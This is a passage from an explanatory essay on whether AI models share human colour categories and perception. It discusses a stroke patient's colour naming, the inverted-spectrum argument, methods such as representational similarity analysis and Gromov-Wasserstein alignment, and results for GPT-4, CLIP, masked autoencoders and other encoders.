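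Each display in the main test had two discs, each with two colours. In the categorisation task RDS had to choose the disc whose colours belonged to the same category, such as two blues, over one whose colours did not, such as brown and red. In the comprehension task he saw the same displays, heard a colour name and chose the disc that contained that colour.

| Task, with chromatic colours | RDS | People of similar age |
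|---|---|---|
| Naming a patch | 34% | 93% |
| Choosing the disc that matches a name | 76% | 99% |
| Choosing the disc with one category | 80% | 90% |

Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues infer that colour categorisation can work independently of naming in adults. The man's own scores support this less than the comparison with other people does, because he scored 76 per cent on comprehension and 80 per cent on categorisation, and guessing would give 50 on both. People of his age found categorisation harder than comprehension, so his categorisation score was only ten points below theirs, and it fell within the range of a group of 39 younger people. His comprehension score was 23 points below normal. The better evidence comes from comparing his answers display by display. If he had used his remaining colour vocabulary to sort the colours, success with a name on one display should have predicted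 success at sorting the same display, and it did not.

So his categorisation was relatively spared, though probably not intact. RDS had also used colour words for about five decades before the stroke, so his case can't show that people would form these categories without language. But it does suggest that a category, once formed, can go on working when the route from colour to word fails. A model could have the same fault. Its encoder might separate blue from green well while the connector or the language model attached the wrong word, and a naming test would then understate how closely its colour categories match people's.

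People with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean, can lose the ability to group different colours while still being able to tell similar ones apart. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* reports that these patients name red, green, blue, yellow, black and white normally but have trouble naming the other basic colours. Telling colours apart, grouping them and naming them seem to be partly separate abilities, and a person or a model can match others on one without matching on the rest.

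### What having a category might consist in

Whether models A, B and C have the same categories depends on what a category is, and people who agree on all the facts above can still disagree about that.

One view is that to have the category green is to use the word "green" correctly, applying it to the right things, withholding it from others and going on in the same way with new cases. This view usually draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It implies that A, B and C all have the category, and that a protanope has it to the extent that he gets the word right. It fits how people judge one another, since nobody examines a child's brain before agreeing that she has learnt "green". But a table that lists a word for every RGB value would also have the category, which many people find hard to accept. RDS is also a difficult case, because he mostly failed with the words but still sorted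 colours into the usual groups. A defender could reply that correct use also includes sorting and matching colours and recognising that turquoise lies between green and blue. That reply is reasonable, but it moves the view towards the next one.

On the second view, a colour is defined by its relations to other colours. Green, for example, is whatever lies between yellow and blue and resembles turquoise more than pink. This view most directly supports comparing the distances between colours in a model with the distances people perceive, and it has a history in arguments about experience.

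In the seventeenth century John Locke imagined that a violet might give one person the sensation that a marigold gives another. Both people learnt the colour words from other speakers, so both call violets violet and nobody notices the difference. This is now called the inverted-spectrum argument. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer asked whether such a swap would go unnoticed. People would notice a simple reversal of the rainbow, because human colour space is lopsided. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person with the two swapped would find lemons dark. Exchanging red and green would be harder to detect, but English has a basic word for light red, "pink", and none for light green. Whether that would reveal the swap depends on whether one thinks such categories belong to the structure of colour or are an accident of English.

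Palmer concluded from this that behavioural evidence has a general limit, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Two sets of experiences are isomorphic if each colour in one corresponds to a colour in the other and all the relations between colours match. He argued that behaviour can reveal differences in these relations, but if the relations are the same, no behavioural test can show whether the experiences themselves differ.

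The constraint has a close parallel in the matrix argument. For any invertible A, we cannot tell from a model's names whether it represents colours as φ(x) or Aφ(x), but we can tell from its cosine similarities unless A is a scaled rotation. On the relational view, stretching a model's whole colour space makes a difference to its categories but rotating it does not, which is sensible because the individual axes of an embedding usually have no special meaning.

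Philosophers who replied to Palmer disagreed about what, if anything, colour experience involves beyond the relations among colours. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that it involves nothing more, because no one can coherently specify two sets of experiences that share all their relations but differ in quality. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) accepts the isomorphism constraint but adds that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside the colour space. People relate red to blood and ripe fruit as well as to orange and purple. The equivalent for a model would be how its colour embeddings relate to its embeddings of objects and words, which a test on plain patches does not measure.

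The third view is that the internal mechanism matters. On this view, a protanope who calls a patch red because it is dark is doing something different from a person who calls it red because of a signal from their L cones, even when they agree. Uchikawa takes this position and concludes that people with two cone types probably lack the mechanism that other people use for colour categories. The best argument for it is practical, since the mechanism determines what happens in conditions that nobody has tested yet, as the deuteranopes' answers under red light illustrate.

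The view is too strong, though, if every difference in mechanism counts. No two brains have the same wiring, so no two people would share the category green. Anyone who holds the view needs to say at what level of detail two mechanisms are the same, which is difficult for a person and a neural network. *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999) is more optimistic, at least about people, arguing that the brain produces colour experience through processes that science can investigate.

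None of these views tells us whether a model experiences colour. Even if the distances between a model's embeddings closely matched human distances, that would only show that the two have a similar structure. Structure doesn't settle questions about experience in people either. Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, discuss whether people with two cone types see a reduced selection of the colours that others see, or colours unlike any that others see. Someone could accept all the measurements and still be unsure which is right. Both answers assume that these people have colour experiences, which we can't take for granted with a model.

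### How much can better naming tests settle?

A natural objection to the four-chip example is that it uses a very poor test, since we would not expect two words to determine how four colours are arranged internally.

Two more colour words are enough to tell the three models apart. If all three also call positions below 0.5 "lime" and positions between 1.3 and 1.7 "turquoise", model A answers lime, green, blue, blue. Model B answers lime, turquoise, turquoise, blue, and model C answers lime, lime, blue, blue. Each new word adds boundaries that further constrain where the colours lie, so it helps to let models and people describe colours freely.

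Graded answers can also distinguish models that use the same colour names, without adding new words. Suppose each model's probability of answering "green" falls smoothly with position x, following 1/(1 + e^(x − 1.5)). All three models most often call chip 2 green, but A does so 62 per cent of the time, B 52 per cent and C 79 per cent. The equivalent for people is the share of speakers who choose each word. This is weaker evidence than it looks for comparing a model with people, because the share reflects disagreement between speakers as well as each speaker's uncertainty.

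New contexts can help even when the names agree perfectly in the original test, as Uchikawa's coloured lights did. But they need a human baseline, because the names people give to colours also change with context. Sayim and Jameson asked 47 English speakers to name the same reddish tile twice within about three minutes, once among colours from widely different categories and once among similar colours. 21 per cent gave the same name both times, and 68 per cent gave an entirely different one. For a greenish tile, 23 per cent gave the same name, and most of the others added or dropped a modifier. Without these figures, a researcher might well call a model unreliable for changing its answers as readily as people do.

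Together, these tests make the reply strong. If a model matched people's graded answers for thousands of colours, in a large vocabulary and under many lights, that would rule out most plausible arrangements that are very different from the human one. Anyone who still held that the answers leave the internal arrangement open would have to explain why such different arrangements would produce such similar answers.

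None of this affects the invertible-matrix argument, because φ(x) and Aφ(x) produce the same scores for every input. One might reply instead that if nothing the model does depends on the matrix, the two arrangements differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit, and it is a mistake to call them different representations.

The arrangement doesn't matter if only the naming step uses the embeddings, but it can matter once something else uses them. A program that searches for pictures of similar colour by cosine similarity would return different pictures for φ(x) and Aφ(x). Training a new classifier on a few examples could also give different results, because the usual training methods are sensitive to distances.

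*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes a way to test how a network arranges colours internally. The experimenters froze a network trained to recognise objects, then trained new final layers on it to sort words by colour, using colours from a few narrow bands of hue. They tested these layers on all the hues between the bands, and repeated the process with the bands shifted slightly. The borders between the classes stayed largely where they were. The training examples didn't specify those borders, so their positions must come mainly from how the frozen network arranges colours. The network had not learnt any colour names, so its naming could not have provided this evidence.

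## Is a model's map of colour similarity the same as a person's?

Colour names reveal little about how a model arranges colours internally, so researchers also measure the arrangement directly. They take a set of colours, find how far apart every pair is for people and for the model, and compare the two sets of distances. Each set of distances, or similarity structure, works like a map. It shows that turquoise is close to green and far from orange, but it gives no colour an absolute position. Researchers compare these maps in two main ways, which can give very different results for the same two maps.

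### Correlating two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the older and simpler method. To compare an encoder with people on 93 colours, a researcher takes each colour's embedding at one layer and computes the distance between every pair, usually as one minus their cosine similarity. She records the 93 × 92 / 2 = 4,278 distances in a table with a row and a column for each colour.

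The human table usually comes from ratings. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who scored pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Each person saw only some of the pairs, and the researchers averaged the scores for each pair.

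The last step is to rank the distances in each table and correlate the two rankings, which gives Spearman's correlation, ρ. If no two distances in a table are equal,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs of colours and d is the gap between a pair's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Researchers use ranks because a cosine distance of 0.2 has no natural equivalent on a scale from 0 to 7. All they need to assume is that larger distances should go with larger ratings.

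RSA assumes that the model's red corresponds to the person's red. It also weights every pair of colours equally, and in a varied set most pairs are plainly different colours. A model can therefore score well by getting the broad layout right, with red nearer to orange than to green, while getting the shades within each region wrong. This is why two of the models in the four-chip example correlated at 0.82 although they differed on the most interesting pair. According to Kawakita and colleagues, even a correlation of 0.9 can reflect agreement between broad categories without any agreement between individual items.

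### Matching colours without labels

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment removes the assumption about which colour corresponds to which. Suppose someone gave you the distances between 93 European cities in two tables, one of them with the names removed, and you had to work out which row was Paris. The algorithm does the same with colours. It searches for the matching that best preserves the distances, by minimising

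Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl, summed over all i, j, k and l.

D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in one system, and D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the other. Kawakita and colleagues first scale both tables of distances to run from 0 to 1. Γ_ik is the weight with which colour i in the first system is matched to colour k in the second, and can be read as a probability. If i is matched to k and j to l, D_ij and D′_kl should be about equal, and the sum grows with the square of any difference between them. Every colour has the same total weight, so the algorithm can't match every colour in one system to the same colour in the other.

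Three colours are enough to show how this differs from RSA. The distances here are invented.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Orange and blue | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Red and blue | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If each colour is matched with the colour of the same name, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.06. If the person's red is instead matched with the model's orange, and the person's orange with the model's red, the person's 0.9 is compared with the model's 0.8, and the person's 1.0 with the model's 1.0. The total falls to 0.02, so the algorithm would select the swap. (The full formula counts each pair twice and multiplies by a constant, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

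The matching rate is the share of colours whose strongest match is the same colour in the other system. Here only blue is matched correctly, so the rate is one in three. Researchers use the labels only at this stage, to check the matches. With 93 colours, random guessing would give a rate of about 1.1 per cent (1/93).

Real tables have too many possible matchings to try every one, and the search easily settles on a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best. Kawakita and colleagues add a term that smooths the problem, run the search 500 times with different amounts of smoothing and random starting points, and keep the solution that fits the distances best.

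Two systems can have a low matching rate even if they represent colour similarly. If colours were spaced evenly around a circle, rotating the circle from one colour to the next would leave the pattern of distances unchanged, so the algorithm could not identify the right matching even between two identical circles. Alignment can work for human colour similarity only because the human map is lopsided, which would also expose most swaps in Palmer's version of the inverted spectrum. The matching rate also counts matching a colour to its nearest neighbour as a complete miss, so some researchers also report how often the right colour is among the best three or five matches.

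### Where the two methods disagree

Kawakita and colleagues used both methods to compare the colour distances from the people with typical colour vision with those from five other sources: a group of 257 people with red-green colour deficiency, OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two colour spaces (RGB with ordinary distances and CIELAB with the CIEDE2000 formula).

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation (ρ) | Colours matched |
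|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB with CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| People with colour deficiency | 0.57 | 7.53% |

A correlation of 0.57 suggests that people with colour deficiency have a roughly similar map, but the alignment matched only seven of the 93 colours. These results are compatible because the maps can share a broad layout even though reds and greens lie much closer together for people with a deficiency. That difference is probably enough to cause the mismatches.

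CIEDE2000 has the second-best correlation in the table, yet it matched the fewest colours. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that colour spaces don't adequately capture human colour similarity. One possible reason is that CIEDE2000 corrects CIELAB mainly for small differences, whereas most pairs among 93 varied colours are far apart. Li and Nagai found that sensitivity can follow a different pattern for large differences. The colour space may also be nearly symmetrical, so that a rotated or mirrored arrangement fits the human distances slightly better than the correct one does. The matching rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. CIEDE2000's rate of 4.30 per cent is only one colour below RGB's, so it doesn't show that CIEDE2000 is worse than RGB at predicting what people see.

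GPT-4's 91.4 per cent matching rate comes from text prompts alone, with no image or vision encoder involved. Each prompt gave two colours as hex codes, the six-character codes for RGB values that web designers use, and asked for a rating of how different they were. The figures, averaged over five runs, measure how well a model can infer human ratings from text about colour, which might include a great deal about hex codes. Kawakita and colleagues also gave colour patches to GPT-4 Vision, which accepts images, and found a similar result with a slightly lower matching rate.

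Similarity ratings are more informative than colour names, but they are still outputs of the model. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, and they say it remains unclear whether its internal representations of colour resemble ours.

### How well groups of people match each other

A matching rate means little without knowing what rate two groups of people would get. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, using ratings of the same 93 colours. For each kind of comparison, they drew two groups of 128 people 20 times and aligned the groups' maps each time.

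| Groups compared | Right colour is the best match | In the best three | In the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Deficient with deficient | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with deficient | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Between two groups with the same kind of colour vision, about half the colours are matched wrongly, but usually to a similar colour. When the groups have different kinds of vision, even the five best matches for a colour rarely include the right one. The search probably didn't miss a good matching, because in the example that the researchers show in detail, the solutions that fit the distances best also had low matching rates.

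The two tables in that example still had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 (this study doesn't use rank correlation). For two typical groups, the usual correlation was 0.88, and 38 per cent of the colours matched. The researchers also built artificial tables that all correlated at about 0.7, but their matching rates ranged from almost perfect to chance. So a correlation of about 0.7 alone doesn't show whether individual colours match.

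GPT-4's 91.4 per cent is well above the rate between two groups of typical people, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 matches people better than they match each other. The 2024 comparison used the average of 426 people, while each group here had 128, so random variation affects both human maps. The best possible rate depends on how many ratings go into each table, so a model's rate should be compared with a human baseline built from the same amount of data.

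These comparisons all use group averages. Each participant rated at most 162 of the possible pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. For now, models are compared with a composite of hundreds of people, and nobody knows how much the members of the typical group differ from one another by this measure.

Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience of colour, and cite their own language-model result as a reason for caution. New Scientist went further, calling the human study the strongest evidence yet that people share their experiences of colour. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* disputes that reading.

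### Image classifiers against human judgements

The figures so far come from people, colour formulas and language models. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of vision models, using networks that are now several generations old. One was a convolutional network, which builds its embeddings by sliding small filters across the picture. Another was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and combines information across them. Both were trained to classify photographs. A third network was trained to copy the style of one picture onto another, a task in which colour matters more.

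Nadler and colleagues compared the networks' embeddings with those of a wavelet algorithm, which has no training on pictures. The algorithm measures how strongly an image varies at different scales in each colour channel and summarises the result in 48 numbers. For plain squares of colour, they correlated the similarity of the embeddings with distances in a colour space designed to be perceptually uniform. The wavelet algorithm scored 0.95, the style-transfer network 0.75, the convolutional network 0.5 and the vision transformer 0.42.

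They then asked 100 people with normal colour vision to look at two blocks, each made of two coloured tiles, and to choose the block whose tiles were more alike. About 12 people judged each of the 200 comparisons. An algorithm scored a point when the choice based on its embeddings matched the one most people had made, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The researchers chose 140 of the 200 pairs of tiles because the wavelet algorithm and the convolutional network strongly disagreed about how similar the two tiles were. The other 60 were benchmark pairs on which the models roughly agreed. The scores differed greatly depending on whether a comparison included a benchmark pair.

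| | All 200 comparisons | 96 with no benchmark pair | 104 with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Convolutional network | 56.5% | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Style-transfer network | 66.0% | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| Wavelet algorithm | 71.0% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Nadler and colleagues conclude that the networks' colour judgements diverge strikingly from ours. The convolutional network did make odd mistakes, such as treating a light brown and a purple as more alike than a light green and a light yellow, though people consistently judged the opposite. But the 56.5 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often it agrees with people about ordinary colours, because of how the researchers chose the pairs. On the comparisons with a benchmark pair, it scored within six points of the wavelet algorithm. Distances in the uniform colour space agreed with the majority on only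 73 per cent of all 200 comparisons, so the task was hard for any measure of colour difference.

Selection explains the vision transformer's result less well, since the model did poorly on both kinds of comparison. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers kept only one number for each image patch, which would have removed most of the information about colour before they measured any distances. The embedding had 196 numbers, the same as the number of patches that a standard vision transformer cuts an image into, but the usual embedding has several hundred numbers for each patch. Later results for vision transformers, which use the full embeddings, are much better.

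The study's most durable finding may be that the style-transfer network did better than the classifiers, which suggests that a network's training task affects how it arranges colour. No layer of the convolutional network predicted human judgements well, but the later layers outperformed the earlier ones.

### Sixteen networks, then eleven transformers

Masafumi Oizumi, who worked on both Kawakita studies, and N. R. Wickramanayaka applied the same methods to vision models in a 2025 preprint. They used RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein alignment to compare sixteen networks with human judgements of colour similarity. *Beyond Color Geometry* reports that their results suggest CLIP, which matches images with captions, comes closest to the fine detail of the human judgements, but it gives no scores, so the size of CLIP's lead is unclear.

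In *Beyond Color Geometry* (July 2026), Ayan Igali and Pakizar Shamoi used a different human reference and reached a different ranking. They tested eleven vision transformers with four kinds of training. Five learnt from images paired with text (three CLIP-type models and two versions of SigLIP, a similar design). Two learnt to classify ImageNet photographs. Two DINOv2 models learnt by self-distillation, in which a network tries to reproduce the output of a copy of itself that sees a different view of the same picture. The last two, masked autoencoders (MAE), learnt to reconstruct the missing pixels after much of each picture was hidden.

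The human reference was COLIBRI, a model of colour naming that the two built with colleagues from a survey of 2,496 people. It describes a colour by its hue, saturation and intensity, and has nine categories of hue, four of saturation and three of intensity. These combine into 86 categories, such as a pale, bright blue, after very dark, very light and greyish colours have been merged into five neutral ones. A colour can belong partly to several categories. Its degree of membership in a category is the product

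μ = μ_H(h) · μ_S(s) · μ_I(i)

in which each factor, between 0 and 1, says how well the colour's hue, saturation or intensity fits. The result is a list of 86 memberships for every colour. If one blue-green belongs 0.7 to one category and 0.3 to the next, and another belongs 0.3 and 0.7, the cosine distance between their lists is 0.28.

Igali and Shamoi rendered the 330 Munsell chips in two ways, as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They then compared each encoder's distances with COLIBRI's by RSA. Since COLIBRI and ordinary colour difference are related, an encoder could score well just by reproducing CIEDE2000. To remove that part, they computed a partial correlation:

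p = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml · ρ_fl) / √[(1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²)]

Here ρ_mf is the correlation between the model and COLIBRI (f stands for fuzzy), ρ_ml is the correlation between the model and the CIEDE2000 distances, and ρ_fl is the correlation between COLIBRI and CIEDE2000. The numerator subtracts the correlation expected if the model and COLIBRI were related only through CIEDE2000, and the denominator rescales the result.

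They also measured categories more crudely, by assigning each chip only the COLIBRI category it fits best. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures whether a chip's embedding lies closer to its own category than to the nearest other one. A standard algorithm also sorted the embeddings into clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures how well these clusters match COLIBRI's categories, with about 0 for random agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

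| Encoder | Training | Rand index | Silhouette | ρ, patches | ρ, spheres | p, spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Reconstruction | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MAE-base | Reconstruction | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2-base | Self-distillation | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Images and text | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B | Object classes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
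| DINOv2-large | Self-distillation | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Images and text | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-L | Images and text | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| SigLIP-L | Images and text | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L | Object classes | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Images and text | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

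The models differ little on the category measures. The Rand index runs from 0.27 to 0.36 and the silhouette from 0.07 to 0.18, with overlapping margins of error. These scores are all low, so none of the encoders groups the chips into tight clusters that match COLIBRI's categories. Only 50 of the 86 categories are the best fit for any chip, and Igali and Shamoi could use only those with at least four chips, which limits what these measures can show.

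The two masked autoencoders clearly lead on the graded measures. On the spheres they score 0.67, against at most 0.58 for any other model. Controlling for CIEDE2000 widens the gap, to 0.47 against at most 0.28. Igali and Shamoi calculated the margins of error by resampling the 330 chips rather than the 54,285 pairs, which is the right choice because each chip appears in 329 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The margins around the masked autoencoders' scores don't overlap with any other model's. The partial correlation is worth computing because a model can correlate with COLIBRI only through CIEDE2000. For example, OpenCLIP-L, a CLIP-type model trained on a different collection of images, has a correlation of 0.44 with COLIBRI, but nothing remains after controlling for CIEDE2000.

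### Through the layers and behind the object

Final embeddings may not show how agreement changes across layers, so Igali and Shamoi repeated the comparison at every layer. The masked autoencoders had the highest agreement with COLIBRI at nearly every depth and were the only models whose agreement did not fall towards the output. In the models trained on images and text, agreement started high and fell steadily. It also fell in DINOv2. In ViT-L, the larger classifier, agreement dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, whereas ViT-B, the smaller one, recovered part of its loss.

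The masked autoencoders also led in the layer analysis, where Igali and Shamoi averaged the outputs for all the patches in the picture for all eleven models. This answers the worry that the masked autoencoders led in the main result because of how their final embeddings were computed. Those embeddings were also patch averages, which might suit a picture with a single colour. For the classifiers, Igali and Shamoi used one special summary output, and for the image-text models they used the embedding that the model compares with captions.

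Igali and Shamoi next used a collection of photographs in which people had labelled the colours of the main object and the background with the eleven basic terms. For each encoder, they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers on the frozen embeddings, to predict the object's colour and the background's colour respectively. The image-text models were the most accurate for the object, and the masked autoencoders were the most accurate for the background. The image-text models were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the object than for the background. This gap was 7 to 11 points for the classifiers and DINOv2, and 2 and 0 points for the masked autoencoders.

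A sensible explanation is that captions mention an object's colour far more often than the background's, while rebuilding pixels requires both equally. But the averaging matters more here than it did for the chips, because an average over all the patches includes the background in proportion to its area. Some of the masked autoencoders' balance between object and background may come from this averaging, and no version of the photograph test treats every model alike. The embeddings also describe whole pictures, without marking where the object ends.

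It isn't obvious which behaviour is more human. People can report the colour of a background, but when describing a picture they usually name the colours of objects. A test on single-colour chips can't distinguish the two kinds of model in this respect, and it favours a model that stores colour without regard to objects.

### Why the two comparisons favour different models

CLIP did best in Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison but ranked in the middle in Igali and Shamoi's. The two results are compatible because the comparisons measured different things.

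People can rate the similarity of any two colours, so their ratings can show that they find red further from green than from purple. COLIBRI's memberships instead come from a naming survey. Each membership function is a triangle or trapezoid that falls to exactly zero at its edges, so any two colours that share no category are at distance 1. Yellow, for example, is as far from blue as from purple. The COLIBRI table therefore contains a good deal of information about neighbouring colours but almost none about how distant colours are arranged, which is where much of the information in similarity ratings lies.

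Ties at the maximum distance also limit how high a correlation can go. If a share q of the pairs is tied there, a model with no ties of its own can't score above √(1 − q³), even if it orders all the other pairs perfectly. For q = 0.8, the limit is 0.70. Igali and Shamoi don't give the share of tied pairs, but a model could reach 0.67 only if that share were no more than about 0.82. So the masked autoencoders may be close to the highest score that COLIBRI allows. Their 0.67 isn't comparable with GPT-4's 0.77 from the Kawakita study, which came from a different kind of table. The ranking of the eleven encoders is not affected, since the same limit applies to all of them.

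The results also depend on the stimuli. CLIP-B's correlation rose from 0.40 on flat patches to 0.56 on shaded spheres. The other two CLIP-type models also improved, while SigLIP-L's correlation fell slightly and those of the masked autoencoders hardly changed. Igali and Shamoi prefer the spheres because they look more like the photographs the encoders learnt from. On flat patches alone, CLIP would have ranked near the bottom, and photographs of painted objects might have changed its rank again. Human ratings also change with the setting, so there is no neutral image of a colour with which to test the models.

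The studies also measure similarity differently. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment scores a model on whether it puts individual colours in their exact places, and CLIP did best on this measure in the 2025 comparison. The main score in *Beyond Color Geometry* is a rank correlation over all pairs of colours. The Kawakita results show that the two measures can disagree considerably. Neither tests the smallest differences people can see, which requires measuring thresholds separately.

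The models in *Beyond Color Geometry* differ in training data, size and patch size as well as training task, so Igali and Shamoi describe the masked autoencoders' lead as an association. Researchers can't yet say that reconstruction training causes the lead, and other studies of such training have had mixed results.

### Does the human reference favour pixel values?

There is a more specific reason to doubt the masked autoencoders' lead. COLIBRI begins by converting a colour's RGB values to hue, saturation and intensity, and these are simple arithmetic on RGB:

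I = (R + G + B) / 3

S = 1 − min(R, G, B) / I

Hue is an angle calculated from the differences between R, G and B. Masked autoencoders learn by predicting pixel values, which are RGB values. An encoder that merely kept those values might therefore agree with COLIBRI without having anything like human colour perception.

Controlling for CIEDE2000 would not correct for the mismatch between COLIBRI's intensity scale and perceived lightness. Green (0, 255, 0) and blue (0, 0, 255) both have an intensity of 85, so COLIBRI gives them the same memberships on that scale, but the green is much lighter both in CIELAB and to the eye. An encoder that treats the two as equally bright would agree with COLIBRI and disagree with CIEDE2000. That agreement would raise the partial correlation, which would look like human structure beyond colour geometry.

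The size of the effect can be worked out from the formula with some invented figures. Suppose that raw RGB distances correlate at 0.65 with COLIBRI and 0.70 with CIEDE2000, and that COLIBRI and CIEDE2000 correlate at 0.60. Then

p = (0.65 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.36)] = 0.23 / 0.57 = 0.40

A system that did nothing to the pixels would get that score, which is close to the masked autoencoders'. The real figures may differ. The example shows only that a high partial correlation doesn't rule out pixel copying.

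CIEDE2000 is also an imperfect measure of the colour differences people see, although *Deep Pursuit of Perceptually Uniform Colour Space* reports that it predicts human data better than straight-line distances in RGB or CIELAB. The partial correlation that controls for CIEDE2000 can therefore combine human structure that it misses with RGB structure that it corrects.

The layer analysis gives the objection some support. The image-text models already agree well with COLIBRI at the input embedding, which in a vision transformer is little more than a weighted sum of the pixels in each patch, and they lose that agreement in later layers. If agreement with COLIBRI measured something that networks have to learn about human colour, one would expect it to rise through the layers, at least in the models trained on captions full of colour words.

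However, people's survey answers determined where each COLIBRI category begins and ends. Pixel values alone don't contain the information that English speakers' green covers a wide range of hues and their yellow a narrow one, so an encoder that only copied pixels should fall short of the best possible score. Nobody knows how far short, so a score of 0.67 doesn't establish whether an encoder has done more than copy pixels.

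Igali and Shamoi offer a similar explanation for their result: rebuilding an image forces a network to keep low-level detail such as colour, which they consider an advantage of masked autoencoders. But keeping colour accurately is different from arranging it as people do, and their evidence is better for the first.

The comparison lacks a baseline for raw RGB, which Kawakita and colleagues scored in the same way as their models. In their study, RGB correlated less well with human ratings (0.60) than CIEDE2000 did (0.71), so an encoder that only preserved pixel values would probably match direct human ratings less well than it matches COLIBRI. Adding raw RGB distances to the table as a twelfth "encoder", and controlling for them as well as CIEDE2000, would show how much of the masked autoencoders' lead remains. This would need no new human data, because the 330 chips and their RGB values are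 already available.

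## Do models tell neighbouring colours apart where people do?

Even neighbouring Munsell chips are usually easy to tell apart by eye, so tables of the distances between chips show little about small colour differences. To find where a model is most and least sensitive to colour, researchers need to test much smaller differences.

A model can agree with people on colour names and overall layout and still differ from them in fine sensitivity. Suppose people see equal steps around a hue circle, and a model places each hue h at h + 4 sin(12h) degrees. No hue would be more than 4 degrees out of place, less than half the 9 degrees between neighbouring Munsell hues, so the names and overall layout would hardly change. But the model's distance between two very similar hues depends on the slope of that formula, 1 + 0.84 cos(12h), which ranges from 0.16 to 1.84. The model would therefore be over eleven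 times as sensitive to some hue changes as to others that look equally large to people.

### Thresholds in people

In 1942 David MacAdam published results from 25,000 trials in which an observer adjusted one colour until it matched another. He drew the scatter of matches around each reference colour as an ellipse on the chromaticity diagram, a flat map of colours that leaves out brightness. Researchers usually assume that the smallest difference an observer can notice is proportional to this scatter. On that assumption, a colour can change more along an ellipse's long axis than along its short one before the observer notices. The ellipses vary in size and direction across the diagram, so equal distances on it aren't equally visible.

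*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* describes a more direct method. On each trial, a person saw three objects, two of them the same colour, and picked the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in three, and the researchers defined the threshold as the colour difference at which people were right two times in three. Measuring thresholds around every colour, in every direction of colour change, would normally take far too many trials. The researchers assumed that the internal noise behind people's errors changes smoothly from one colour to the next, which let them map thresholds across a whole plane of equally luminous colours with about 6,000 trials for each of eight people. To check the map, they mixed in another 6,000 trials per person that they did not use to build it. The thresholds from those trials correlated with the map's predictions at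 0.84 on average.

Thresholds were lowest near the grey of the background and rose with distance from it. The threshold ellipses were mostly elongated towards grey, so people were worse at noticing a change in saturation than a change in hue. Euclidean distance in CIELAB matched these ellipses badly. CIEDE2000 came much closer, so it is a reasonable stand-in for human thresholds, although its designers built it for larger colour differences.

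Human thresholds vary more in size than in shape. The contours from the eight participants were about five times as large as MacAdam's, as expected when the task and the objects differ. Thresholds also depend on the background a person has adapted to, an effect that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call profound in *Chromatic Adaptation Systematically Reshapes Human Color Discrimination Thresholds*.

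An encoder has no threshold in this sense, because it produces the same embedding every time it processes the same patch, and almost any change to the RGB values changes the embedding slightly. To compare it with people, a researcher has to decide how large a change in the embedding counts as a noticeable difference, or attach a component that can answer questions about the patches.

### Comparing encoders with human regions

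Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, made the broadest such comparison, with about 50 trained encoders. They chose 18 reference colours and four levels of chroma, from 5 (nearly grey) to 80 (very vivid), at fixed luminance. They used CIEDE2000 to mark out the roughly elliptical region around each reference where people can't tell the colours from it.

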